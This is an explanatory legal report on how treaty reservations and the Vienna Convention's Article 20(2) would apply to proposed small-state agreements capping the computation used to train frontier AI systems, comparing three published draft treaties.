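# Treaty reservations in an agreement among a few states on frontier AI training

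## Treaty reservations and the proposed limits on AI training

A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change part of it for itself. Governments attach reservations to treaties on many subjects, such as human rights, extradition and the environment. When a treaty has 150 members, an exception for one often changes little for the rest. Reservations fit less easily into an agreement among a few rival states, where each gives up something valuable because the others do too.

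Since 2023, researchers have drafted several pacts under which member states would cap the computation anyone may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) system, in the hope of preventing a system that nobody can control. As of December 2026, no state has signed one. If states ever negotiate a cap, some will want exceptions, perhaps for a military laboratory or a medical project. A state that fails to get its exception into the text may try to add it as a reservation when it joins, and treaty law would determine whether that reservation is valid.

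### Treaties, parties and reservations

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969 and in force since January 1980, sets out the basic rules. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so a "convention", a "protocol" and an "agreement" can all be treaties.

Article 2 also sorts states by how far they have gone with a treaty. A negotiating state took part in drawing up and adopting the text. A contracting state has consented to be bound, for instance by ratifying, whether or not the treaty is in force. A party has consented, and the treaty is in force for it. Suppose Britain, India and Japan adopt a text that enters into force on the second ratification. All three are negotiating states. Japan ratifies first and becomes a contracting state. When Britain ratifies, both become parties. If India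 never ratifies, it remains only a negotiating state, while Brazil, which did not negotiate the text, can become a party by joining years later. These distinctions matter for Article 20(2), which uses two of the terms in the same sentence and requires every party to accept a reservation to certain small treaties.

The Convention defines a reservation as a unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", that a state makes when signing, ratifying, accepting, approving or acceding to a treaty, and by which it purports to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions in their application to itself. A party that wants an exception five years after joining therefore cannot file a reservation and has to seek an amendment or some other way out. The definition requires only that the state "purports" to change the legal effect, so a statement can be a reservation and still fail to have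 the effect the state wanted.

Suppose four households share a well and agree in writing that nobody will use a hose during a drought. The first household signs but adds a note, called a reservation, saying that the ban does not cover its vegetable beds. The second signs and adds that it takes "hose" to mean a garden hose, not the drip line under its hedge. Treaty lawyers call this second kind of note an interpretative declaration, because it states how the household reads a word that all four have accepted and does not claim an exemption from the rule. The third household writes back to the first that it does not accept the exception for vegetables, which is an objection.

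The International Law Commission's *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011) defines an interpretative declaration as a unilateral statement by which a state purports to specify or clarify the meaning or scope of a treaty or some of its provisions. The Commission, a body of jurists, drafted the Vienna Convention for the United Nations. The Convention does not mention interpretative declarations, according to a United Nations report on reservations, and therefore has no procedure for accepting or rejecting them.

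That gap gives states a motive to present a reservation as an interpretative declaration. When some delegations at the Vienna conference wanted to treat the two alike, Sir Humphrey Waldock, the conference's expert consultant, warned against it. According to another United Nations report, Waldock explained that states mostly chose interpretative declarations to avoid the rules that govern reservations. The phrase "however phrased or named" guards against this abuse, because a statement that reduces a state's duty is a reservation even if the state calls it a declaration. The Commission's draft guidelines, in a United Nations document, also apply the term to a statement a state makes as it joins a treaty to exclude a provision, even when the treaty expressly allows that exclusion.

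### What a cap on training would measure

An AI system learns during a training run, in which computers adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, until its outputs improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines training broadly, including both pre-training, the first large run on general data, and later adjustments such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The paper, called the MIRI draft in this report, was written by four people who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California.

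The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that the computers perform. A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which a pact would ban a run or put it under supervision. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set the limit by what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, whereas FLOP can be counted.

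Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The length of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the combined speed of the chips. Scher and colleagues calculate this for 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the top speed, which gives roughly the same 990 trillion operations per second for each chip. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about two years. The MIRI draft allows people to keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them because such a cluster, though able to exceed 10^22 FLOP, would take so long to reach 10^24.

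Verification is how states check that the others are keeping to the cap. The MIRI draft's methods for monitoring chips include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, and rerunning a declared computation to see whether it matches the declaration. These methods depend on knowing where the chips are, so larger clusters would have to be housed in declared facilities, which are data centres that a party has reported and opened to monitoring.

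A fixed threshold also becomes less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model about as capable as one that needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier. The power to change the threshold is therefore nearly as important as the threshold itself, and it is one of the main points on which the published drafts differ.

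### Three published drafts

The oldest of the three, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is by Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture. It draws some principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention and is short, at fourteen articles. The second, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and is called the book draft below. The third, the MIRI draft, came out in November 2025. Most of its wording matches the book draft, and its fifteen articles are in the same order, but it gives control to far fewer states.

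| | Miotti draft | Book draft | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended members | All states; in force 60 days after the second ratification | States worldwide, with one vote each in a conference | United States and China first, then as many others as possible |
| Banned | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP; above 10^23 for further training of a finished model | Same as the book draft |
| Supervised | Above 10^21 FLOP | Above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^22 FLOP |
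| Who inspects | An agency that the parties have yet to negotiate | A new International Superintelligence Agency | American and Chinese inspectors, with a technical body that coordinates the work |
| Who changes thresholds | The future agency; parties review them every year | The agency's secretariat, with a majority of a 15-seat council | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
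| Who amends the text | No article | All parties | The Executive Council (at first the United States and China), by consensus |
| Leaving | 6 months' notice | 12 months' notice, and surrender or disabling of large chip clusters | Same as the book draft |
| Article on reservations | None | None | None |

All three proposals would ban training runs that developers were already carrying out when the drafts appeared. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft counts about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. A state that joined would give up something its companies already do, which alone makes requests for exceptions likely.

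The three drafts share the figure of 10^24 but count operations differently. The Miotti draft counts single-precision operations, which use 32-bit numbers. The other two count the 16-bit equivalent or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. Since developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, parties to the Miotti draft would first have to agree on a conversion, and a state could exploit the uncertainty.

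The two drafts differ most on who makes decisions. The book draft creates a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states that the parties elect. A majority can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. A proposed training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency may extend that period. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council initially consists of only the United States and China. A run of that size in France would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors present in the building. France could recommend an amendment, but the Council would have no duty to adopt it.

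The book draft handles amendment very differently. A third of the parties must support considering a proposal, and then every party must accept it. Under a quicker route, a change passes if the council recommends it and no party rejects it within 90 days, but a single state can still block it. The Miotti draft has no article on amendment, so the general rules in Articles 39 and 40 of the Vienna Convention would apply.

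All three allow a state to withdraw only if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. But the two 2025 drafts make leaving harder. During the year of notice, the departing state must transfer its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to approved control or make them permanently inoperable. Afterwards, the remaining parties may still act against it, by force as a last resort, if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

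Especially under the MIRI draft, a middle power would have little say over the rules after joining and would face serious consequences for leaving. It has the most leverage when it joins, and treaty law lets it use that leverage by making a reservation.

### The missing article on reservations

None of the drafts permits or forbids reservations. The MIRI draft has fifteen articles, covering subjects from training thresholds and chip monitoring to withdrawal, but its closest provision is a sentence in Article I that requires each party to carry out all the other obligations in the agreement. A lawyer could cite this sentence as a sign that the drafters wanted every party to accept the whole agreement, but it describes what parties owe and does not prohibit a state from joining on narrower terms.

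The drafts allow some flexibility, including lighter inspection of sensitive sites and exemptions for activities such as medical technology. Unlike a reservation, which a state makes for its own benefit, these allowances come from the pact's own institutions.

The omission looks more like unfinished work than a decision. The book draft opens by admitting that its authors are "not well-versed in international law", and they expect experts to rework the text. Neither of the 2025 drafts has an article on signature, ratification or entry into force, although both set deadlines that run from entry into force. Miotti did write such an article, and an article on reservations would normally appear next to it, so its absence there is a little more surprising.

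A state could easily try to present a reservation as an interpretation of the treaty. Suppose a government joins with a statement that it understands the cap not to cover fine-tuning of its existing models. The MIRI draft defines a training run to include fine-tuning, and it sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models older than the agreement. Under that draft, the statement would reduce the state's obligations and would therefore be a reservation, whatever its title. The Miotti draft does not define a training run. Its cap depends on the computation required to "develop" a system, so a government could argue with some plausibility that it was only explaining how it understood that word.

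If a treaty does not mention reservations, general treaty law determines whether states may make them. Under Article 19 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state may formulate a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty allows only specified reservations that do not include it, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, meaning its essential aims. Only the last restriction can apply when a treaty does not mention reservations, so states may in principle formulate any reservation that is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Article 20 determines whose acceptance the reservation needs, which varies with the type of treaty.

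The United States signed the Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. In a pact that includes the United States, the Convention's rules would therefore bind it only so far as they are also customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do and accept as binding. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a guide to the Convention, describes it as a codification of established custom, but elsewhere on the same page refers more cautiously to "a large number of customary norms". The more cautious description is safer, so any claim that a particular rule on reservations is custom needs its own evidence.

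### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China, the two states that matter most to the proposed limits, have begun to talk about AI. Economic officials from both countries first discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington during Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September 2026. They agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on a regular dialogue, with an exchange due in November.

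Each government published its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The Chinese State Council wrote of a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the two accounts differ less than their wording suggests. The MIRI draft uses artificial superintelligence to mean an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. So the American wording is not a sign that the two governments have started negotiating over superintelligence in that sense.

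China and the US have not agreed to limit AI training. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported for the Associated Press that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement was light on detail. A November statement on human control of military AI concerns how armed forces use AI systems, not how much computation goes into training them. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Those limits are for companies, to which treaty law does not apply.

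September's channel is an early step on the path that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their agreement. Their first stage consists of joint declarations and the first tracking of chips. The second adds secure lines between senior officials and advance notice of major training runs, which neither government has announced. Negotiations over a cap come in the third stage and a formal agreement in the fourth. In the abstract of their conference version (2026), which appeared in July, Scher and colleagues still conceded that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. MIRI replies that many policies lack political will until that suddenly changes, and names an alarming crisis or a near miss as possible triggers. Governments that negotiate after a crisis tend to use whatever text is available, and the available texts contain nothing on reservations.

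## Where the every-party consent rule comes from and what it says

A pact that does not mention reservations falls under the general rules in Articles 19 and 20 of the Vienna Convention. For a small group of states, Article 20(2), the every-party consent rule, matters most because it allows a single member to keep a reserving state out. Until the early 1950s, the United Nations applied much the same rule to treaties of every size. The Convention's drafters dropped the rule for large treaties but kept it for small ones. Most of the difficulties with Article 20(2) come from their trouble telling the two apart.

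### The old rule and the Genocide Convention

The old rule treated a treaty as a contract. A state that ratified with a reservation was offering the others a different text from the one they had adopted, and they were free to refuse it. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966) describe a reservation to a bilateral treaty as a new proposal that reopens the negotiations, so there is no treaty unless both states agree on it.

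The League of Nations applied the same reasoning to treaties with many members. According to Waldock's *First Report on the Law of Treaties* (1962), the League's Council endorsed it in 1927 for use by the Secretary-General as depositary, the official who receives ratifications and informs the other states. The United Nations continued the practice. Before a convention entered into force, a state could join with a reservation only if every state that had ratified or acceded by the date of entry into force consented. After that, the state needed the consent of every state that had already joined. The Secretary-General wrote to those states and took silence as consent.

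States in the Americas followed a different rule, set out in a 1932 resolution of the Pan-American Union's governing board. A treaty applied between a reserving state and the states that accepted its reservation, but not between it and the states that refused, so one refusal did not shut the reserving state out of the whole treaty.

The two approaches came into conflict over the Genocide Convention of 1948. Some states attached reservations, others objected, and in 1950 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a reserving state could still be a party. In 1951 the Court answered, by seven votes to five, that it could if its reservation was compatible with the Convention's object and purpose. Each party could judge compatibility for itself and regard a state whose reservation it found incompatible as outside the Convention, even if another party regarded that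 state as a party.

The majority limited this answer to the Genocide Convention because of that treaty's special character. Genocide was already unlawful even for states that had signed no treaty against it, so the Convention was universal in reach. Its purpose was also purely humanitarian, with no individual advantage or disadvantage for any member. A treaty built on exchanged concessions lacks that character. The majority recognized the "undisputed value" of the principle that every party must accept a reservation, but denied that it had been "transformed into a rule of law", partly because states had objected to reservations too rarely to establish such a rule.

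Four of the five dissenting judges, Guerrero, McNair, Read and Hsu Mo, thought that the law already required unanimous consent. They also argued that the compatibility test was subjective because each state would apply it for itself, so nobody could be certain who was a party. The fifth, Alvarez, thought that the Genocide Convention allowed no reservations.

The International Law Commission shared the dissenters' worry about subjectivity and recommended in 1951 that the UN keep the unanimous consent rule, with small changes. It argued that states accept limits on their freedom "on the understanding that the other participating States will accept the same limitations". In January 1952 the General Assembly instead told the Secretary-General to circulate reservations and objections to new UN treaties and leave each state to draw its own legal conclusions. In practice, most states that raised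 no objection then treated the reserving state as a party, so something close to the American system came into use without being formally adopted.

### How the drafters separated small treaties from large ones

In 1961 the Commission made Waldock its special rapporteur on treaties, the member who prepares its drafts. His two predecessors had disagreed about reservations. Hersch Lauterpacht thought existing law required unanimous consent, but he found the rule unsatisfactory and suggested replacing it with a two-thirds majority or a ruling by a committee or court. Gerald Fitzmaurice wanted to return to unanimous consent. Waldock abandoned it for large treaties. He argued that nearly a hundred states might now negotiate a single text, and that the objection of one or a few should not exclude a willing member. He also thought people exaggerated the harm reservations do, because most concern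 a particular point that one state finds difficult. He argued that a government that could not accept a certain reservation should get a clause prohibiting it during negotiations.

Waldock kept the old rule for small treaties, which he called "plurilateral". These were treaties open to a restricted number of parties and dealing with matters of concern only to them. He admitted that the line was hard to draw. A purely numerical test would scarcely work, since nobody could say how many parties made a treaty too large, and a regional treaty might have many members. The subject of a treaty did not settle the matter either. For example, a regional treaty fixing common tariffs directly affects traders in outside states, so in one sense it is of general concern, yet he had no doubt that it was plurilateral. He contrasted it with treaties on sharing meteorological information or suppressing the traffic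 in women, which deal with matters of general interest in a general way.

Waldock's draft would have given a say over reservations to every state that took part in adopting a plurilateral treaty, and a single objection would have excluded the reserving state. A government could have abused this rule by blocking another's entry and then never joining. Waldock therefore proposed that an objection should lapse if the objecting state had not joined within twelve months. Once the treaty was in force and four years had passed since its adoption, only the parties would have a say.

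The International Law Commission accepted the principle but dropped the name. Its 1962 draft exempted any treaty concluded "between a small group of States" from the flexible system. Governments asked whether that was precise enough. The Commission then concluded that the number of negotiating states was important, but that their intention for the treaty to apply in its entirety between all the parties was decisive. It rewrote the exemption around that intention, producing the text of the every-party consent rule.

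The Vienna conference met in 1968 and 1969 to turn the Commission's draft into a convention. France proposed a separate category of "restricted multilateral treaties", which would have brought back something like Waldock's classification. The adopted Convention contains no such category and does not define small treaties. Its Article 20(2) differs from the 1966 draft only in saying "a treaty" instead of "the treaty". Lawyers therefore have to apply the test to each agreement rather than look up whether it belongs to a recognised class.

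### What Article 20(2) requires

Under Article 20(2), a reservation needs every party's acceptance when the limited number of negotiating states and the treaty's object and purpose show that each state agreed to the treaty only on condition that all of it would apply between all the parties.

The Convention gives no figure for a "limited number". Szafarz mentioned twelve in a 1970 article on reservations, but the drafters had rejected a purely numerical test, so twelve can only be a rough guide.

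Articles 19 and 20(2) use the phrase "object and purpose" differently. Under Article 19, lawyers compare a particular reservation with the treaty's aims to see whether the two conflict, while under Article 20(2) they use those aims to determine what kind of bargain the states made, regardless of the reservation's content. A modest reservation that is compatible with the treaty's aims can therefore still need every party's acceptance.

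Applying a treaty "in its entirety between all the parties" means applying the whole text between every pair of members. Some treaties are plainly not meant to work that way. The International Law Commission mentioned the General Act for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes and certain labour conventions, which let each state choose between differing provisions. If the text itself lets members take on different duties, it is hard to argue that identical duties were essential to them.

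Full application must also have been essential to "each one" of the states. On a strict reading, the rule does not apply if the two most powerful members would have refused a partial treaty but the others would have signed one. Governments seldom announce what they would have refused, so Article 20(2) refers to what "appears" from the number of states and the treaty's aims. A government cannot bring a treaty under the rule merely by declaring years later that it would never have signed a partial one. A sentence to that effect in the preamble would carry more weight, because Article 31 of the Convention makes the preamble part of the context for interpreting a treaty's purpose.

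The four households that share a well, from the earlier example, meet the rule's conditions. They are few, and their hose ban is meant to make the water last through a drought. Three households gain little by saving water if the fourth drains the well, so each can be taken to have agreed because all the others did. An agreement among the same households to exchange rainfall readings would have just as few parties, but that alone would not bring it under the rule. If one household kept its Sunday readings private, the others would still get nearly everything they wanted.

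A demanding purpose is also not enough by itself. Suppose 150 states negotiate a ban on a weapon, and each would give it up only if all the others did. The purpose suggests that the treaty should apply in full between all the parties, but the number of negotiating states is not limited, so Article 20(2) does not apply, and states that want to exclude reservations have to write a prohibition into the text. Both conditions must be met because the drafters joined number and purpose with "and". A strong intention probably cannot make up for a large number of negotiating states, even if the Commission regarded intention as the decisive point, because the Commission added intention to the requirement of a limited number and did not replace that requirement.

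#### Why the number of negotiating states counts

Article 20(2) refers to the states that drew up the text, not those that join later. The International Law Commission explained in a comment on the definitions that an article should refer to negotiating states wherever it concerns the intention underlying the treaty. States form that intention while they negotiate, and states that join later cannot change it.

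Counting members instead would produce odd results. Six states might negotiate a treaty that depends on full application, and ninety more might accede over the next twenty years. If the current membership determined the rule, a reservation would need everyone's acceptance in the first year but only one state's in the twentieth, although the text had not changed. A large treaty could also be treated as small in its early days, when few states had ratified it. More than sixty states signed the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, for example, but the conventions could enter into force after only two ratifications. The Commission had pointed out in 1951 that a handful of early members of such a treaty could accept one another's reservations and confront the other signatories with what was virtually a new convention.

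#### Who has to accept

Article 20(2) requires acceptance "by all the parties", but a treaty has no parties until it enters into force, and many states file their reservations before then, when they ratify. The Commission's 2011 *Guide to Practice* resolves this by requiring acceptance from all the contracting states. Its guideline on treaties that have to be applied in their entirety (number 4.1.2 in the text from the Centre for International Law) also requires the reservation to be permissible and in proper form. A state that negotiated the treaty but has not consented to it therefore has no veto, whereas under Waldock's 1962 draft it could have had one for a time.

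Acceptance need not be a formal act. A state accepts a reservation if it raises no objection within the time limit, normally twelve months. Alain Pellet, the French lawyer who prepared the Guide as special rapporteur, had once listed Article 20(2) among the provisions that require express acceptance, but in his *Twelfth report on reservations to treaties* (2007) he called that reference "obviously erroneous".

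### The neighbouring rules

Article 20(2) is one of several provisions that determine whose agreement a reservation needs.

| Provision | When it applies | Whose acceptance the reservation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Article 19 | The treaty prohibits the reservation or allows only others, or the reservation is incompatible with the object and purpose | The state may not make the reservation |
| Article 20(1) | The treaty expressly authorises the reservation | Nobody's, unless the treaty requires it |
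| Article 20(2) | Few states negotiated the treaty, and each relied on its full application | Every party's |
| Article 20(3) | The treaty founds an international organisation | That of the organisation's competent organ, unless the treaty provides otherwise |
| Article 20(4) | All other cases, unless the treaty provides otherwise | One other contracting state's |

A reservation must first satisfy Article 19. If it doesn't, acceptance by another state does not make it permissible, according to the 2011 guidelines in the Centre for International Law's text. An earlier draft of the guidelines would have deemed such a reservation permissible if the depositary had expressly informed all the contracting states of the problem and none had objected, but the Commission left this out of the final version. If all the members of a small treaty want the exception, they can amend the text, but that is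 a change to the treaty rather than acceptance of a reservation.

Article 20(1) covers reservations that a treaty expressly authorises. The states have consented to these in advance by writing the permission into the treaty. Pellet knew of no case in which a state had then expressly accepted such a reservation, and thought doing so would be redundant. The 1966 draft covered reservations "expressly or impliedly authorized", but the adopted text has only "expressly". Because of this deletion, a state cannot avoid the need for acceptance under the later paragraphs by claiming that a treaty's silence on reservations authorises them.

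Treaties that found organisations have their own rule because the organisation's members have to work under one constitution. The drafters knew of a recent dispute over a declaration that India had attached to its acceptance of the convention founding the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization. The General Assembly discussed the declaration in 1959 and passed the matter to the organisation, which settled it without resolving the legal questions. Article 20(3) leaves the decision on a reservation to the organisation's competent organ, but the Convention does not settle what happens when a small treaty that depends on full application also founds an organisation. Waldock had covered that case in 1962 with wording that sent the reservation to the organ whether the treaty was plurilateral or multilateral. The final text omits that wording, so a state could argue for the organ's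 approval, for every party's acceptance, or for both.

Article 20(4), the general default rule, descends from the Pan-American practice. A reserving state becomes a contracting state as soon as one other contracting state accepts its reservation, and its treaty relations then differ from one state to another. The conference made this rule more generous to reserving states than the Commission had intended. Under the 1966 draft, an objection stopped the treaty from entering into force between the two states concerned unless the objecting state indicated otherwise. An attempt to reverse that presumption failed in 1968, but the Soviet Union tried again in 1969 and succeeded. The treaty now enters into force between the two states despite an objection, unless the objecting state definitely declares otherwise.

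In the well example, the first household has exempted its vegetable beds from the hose ban, and the third has objected. Under the general default rule, the second household's acceptance would be enough to bring the first into the agreement with its exemption. Under the every-party consent rule, the third household's objection is enough to keep the first out until the first drops its exemption.

### Is the test too vague?

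The drafters left few examples of treaties that Article 20(2) would cover. Waldock's common tariff is the clearest. Commentators have added other schemes of economic integration, and agreements among the states along a river to build a dam or develop the basin. These are easy cases, because a customs union does not work if one member is exempt from part of the common tariff, nor does a dam that one of the states has not agreed to. Many treaties fall between these cases and the exchange of rainfall readings, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about them.

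Critics complain that the test offers little help with those, because it contains no number and depends on what a group of governments regarded as essential. Waldock argued in 1962 that the Court's compatibility test could work only if states could always take their disagreements to an independent judge, which they could not. The same objection applies to the test that replaced his own category. A reserving state will say that the general default rule applies and that one acceptance has made it a member, while an objecting state will say that Article 20(2) applies and that the reserving state has not joined. Unless the treaty provides for a court or another arbiter, nobody has the authority to decide between them. Under the 1952 instructions, the UN Secretary-General does not rule on the effect of reservations either.

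State practice has not filled the gap, since states have seldom invoked the rule. This is probably because a few governments negotiating something vital tend to agree on exceptions during the talks or prohibit reservations outright, which leaves no reservations for Article 20(2) to govern. The shortage of cases is therefore weaker evidence against the rule than it seems, but a government relying on the rule would still have few precedents to cite.

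The answer to the critics is that the drafters wanted a flexible test. They had tried a simpler one, "a small group of States", but governments found that too imprecise as well. A fixed number would be certain but arbitrary, since a treaty among thirteen states can depend on full performance as much as a treaty among twelve. The International Law Commission later had years to reconsider the test. Its *Reservations to treaties*, a timeline of its later work on the subject, lists seventeen reports by Pellet between 1995 and 2011, after which guideline 4.1.2 repeated the 1969 test almost word for word. This is a convincing defence of the criterion, but it does not answer the complaint that nobody is in charge of applying it.

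### The United States, China and customary law

China acceded to the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* in 1997, but the United States never ratified it and is not among the 116 parties on its status list. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still bind outside states as custom, so how far Article 20(2) applies between the United States and China depends on how much of it has become custom.

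There is good evidence for the principle that reservations to plurilateral treaties require the consent of all the parties. In 1962 Waldock thought it "generally accepted", although almost everything else about reservations was in dispute. The members of the International Law Commission disagreed about large treaties but agreed that in a small group unanimous acceptance must be presumed necessary unless there was some indication otherwise. When governments criticised the wording of the exemption for small treaties, the Commission refined it.

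There is less evidence that the exact test in Article 20(2) is custom. Custom requires state practice, and states have rarely used the article. In 1951 the Court's majority refused to treat unanimous consent as a rule of law, partly because states had made so few objections. The Commission added the conditions on object and purpose and each state's consent even later, when it revised its 1962 draft. The idea that every member of a small, tightly bound treaty must accept a reservation can probably be treated as custom, but it is doubtful that each phrase of Article 20(2) has the same status.

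The doubt may matter less than it seems. Suppose the United States joined a pact with a reservation that China rejected, and American lawyers argued that Article 20(2) does not apply to a state outside the Convention. They would then have to identify the rule that does apply. Earlier practice would not help them, because the League and the early United Nations required unanimous consent for treaties of any size. They would have to show that the flexible default rule is custom but its exception for small treaties is not. That would be difficult, because the Commission proposed the rule and the exception together and the conference adopted them in the same article.

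## Whether a pact on AI training would fall under the rule

Article 20(2) applies only if few states negotiated the treaty and each joined only because the whole text would apply between all the parties. For a cap on AI training, the second condition is easier to argue, since a state gives up its largest training runs mainly so that its rivals will give up theirs. Whether the first is met depends on who negotiates, and proposals range from two governments to nearly two hundred.

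### Two states

If the United States and China negotiated a pact that nobody else could join, neither could make a reservation in the legal sense. A state that sought a change after signing would be asking to renegotiate. Under Guideline 1.6.1 of the 2011 *Guide to Practice*, in the text from the Centre for International Law, a statement is not a reservation, whatever the state calls it, if the state makes it after signing or initialing a bilateral treaty, but before the treaty enters into force, to seek a change from the other side.

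Suppose the US Senate approved the pact on condition that the cap did not cover one military laboratory. If China agreed, the two countries would have a different treaty that exempted the laboratory. If China refused, the United States could ratify the original text or have no treaty. The every-party consent rule would add nothing, because each side can already block any change. In a larger treaty, a state that says nothing about a reservation for twelve months normally counts as accepting it. The Senate's condition would not be a reservation, so Chinese silence would leave the laboratory under the cap.

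Either country could still make an interpretative declaration. If the other accepts it, the declared meaning counts under guideline 1.6.3 as an authentic interpretation, which is the two parties' own agreed reading of their treaty. Here too, silence does not count as acceptance. The two countries could use such a declaration to settle whether several data centres working on one model are carrying out one training run or several.

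Scher and colleagues want the American and Chinese coalition to grow, and the legal position would change once a third state could join. Under Article 15 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state can accede only if the treaty allows it, the negotiating states had agreed to it, or all the parties agree later. If the pact were closed, a state such as Japan would need consent from the United States and China to join, and they could insist that it drop its reservation first. If the pact were open to any state, Japan could accede with a reservation attached. Two is certainly a limited number of negotiating states, so whether every party had to accept Japan's reservation would depend on the pact's purpose.

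### From a small group to the whole world

A pact negotiated by three to about fifteen states plausibly meets the rule's condition on the number of states. A group such as the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the Netherlands would be small on any reasonable view.

The way a small group adopts its text also makes it easier to believe that each government relied on the whole of it. Under Article 9, the states that draw up a treaty adopt it by the consent of all of them, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless they choose another rule. When everyone has to consent, each government can refuse a text that leaves out something it needs. At a conference, some governments may have voted against an article they later call essential.

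A middle-sized pact is harder to classify. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and NATO's 32 members sign. Under the conference rule, 22 of these 33 states would be enough to adopt the text, so the NATO members could adopt it against China's wishes. A cap without China would be of little use, but a group that can outvote one of its two most important members does not look much like the small circle the drafters had in mind.

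The rule could arguably apply anyway. In the United Nations' *Summary record of the 20th meeting* (2010), the Czech delegate, Šturma, commented on the guideline that restates Article 20(2). Šturma agreed that the idea of a plurilateral treaty had changed and now meant one "the integrity of which must be ensured". On this view, the number of states is mainly a clue to what they intended, and 33 states that clearly depended on one another could qualify. But this was one government's comment on a draft, and the final guideline kept the words "limited number". The International Law Commission also only recommended that the General Assembly take note of the Guide, so the Guide could not change the Convention's wording. A government in a pact of this size would be unwise to rely on Article 20(2).

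Finke also uses "reservation" more loosely than treaty law does. The paper describes reservation provisions as covering any modification of a treaty after it enters into force, and treats the conditions for raising the cap as one kind. A clause that raises the cap for everyone is a term of the treaty. It doesn't exempt any individual state, and it doesn't need any state's acceptance under Article 20.

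If nearly all the world's governments negotiated the text, it would not meet the condition about the number of negotiating states, however much those states depended on one another. Miotti's draft is open for signature by all states. It also needs only two ratifications, which is a further weakness because two small countries with no large data centres could bring it into force between themselves. A government that would accept the cap only if all its rivals did would be unlikely to agree to that clause.

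The 2025 drafts have no article on entry into force, so under Article 24(2) of the Convention the treaty would enter into force only once all the negotiating states had consented to be bound. This fits much better with the idea that each state relies on all the others. It is weak evidence, though, because negotiators would certainly add an article on entry into force.

### Why one state's exemption matters to all the others

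Gerald Fitzmaurice, Waldock's predecessor as special rapporteur, distinguished reciprocal, integral and interdependent duties in his reports of the late 1950s. Reciprocal duties are owed between pairs of states. If France stops granting privileges to Brazilian diplomats, Brazil can do the same to French ones without affecting other countries. Integral duties bind a state whatever other states do, so one state's genocide does not entitle another to commit genocide. Each party performs an interdependent duty only because all the others perform it. Fitzmaurice's example was disarmament. A state that secretly keeps its missiles threatens every state that destroyed its own, and none of them can rearm against it without also threatening the others.

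A cap on training resembles disarmament in this respect. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. If one capable state were exempt, the other parties' restraint would therefore achieve only a fairly short delay. Exempting a party with no AI industry would also matter, because companies can build data centres abroad. If Iceland exempted its territory from the cap, foreign developers would have a reason to move their largest runs there.

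Finke's paper supports the same conclusion using a different rule. Article 62 of the Convention allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent. Finke thinks a likely example would be an outside state gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have. If the members' consent depends on outside states being behind in AI, it must depend at least as much on the other members keeping to the cap.

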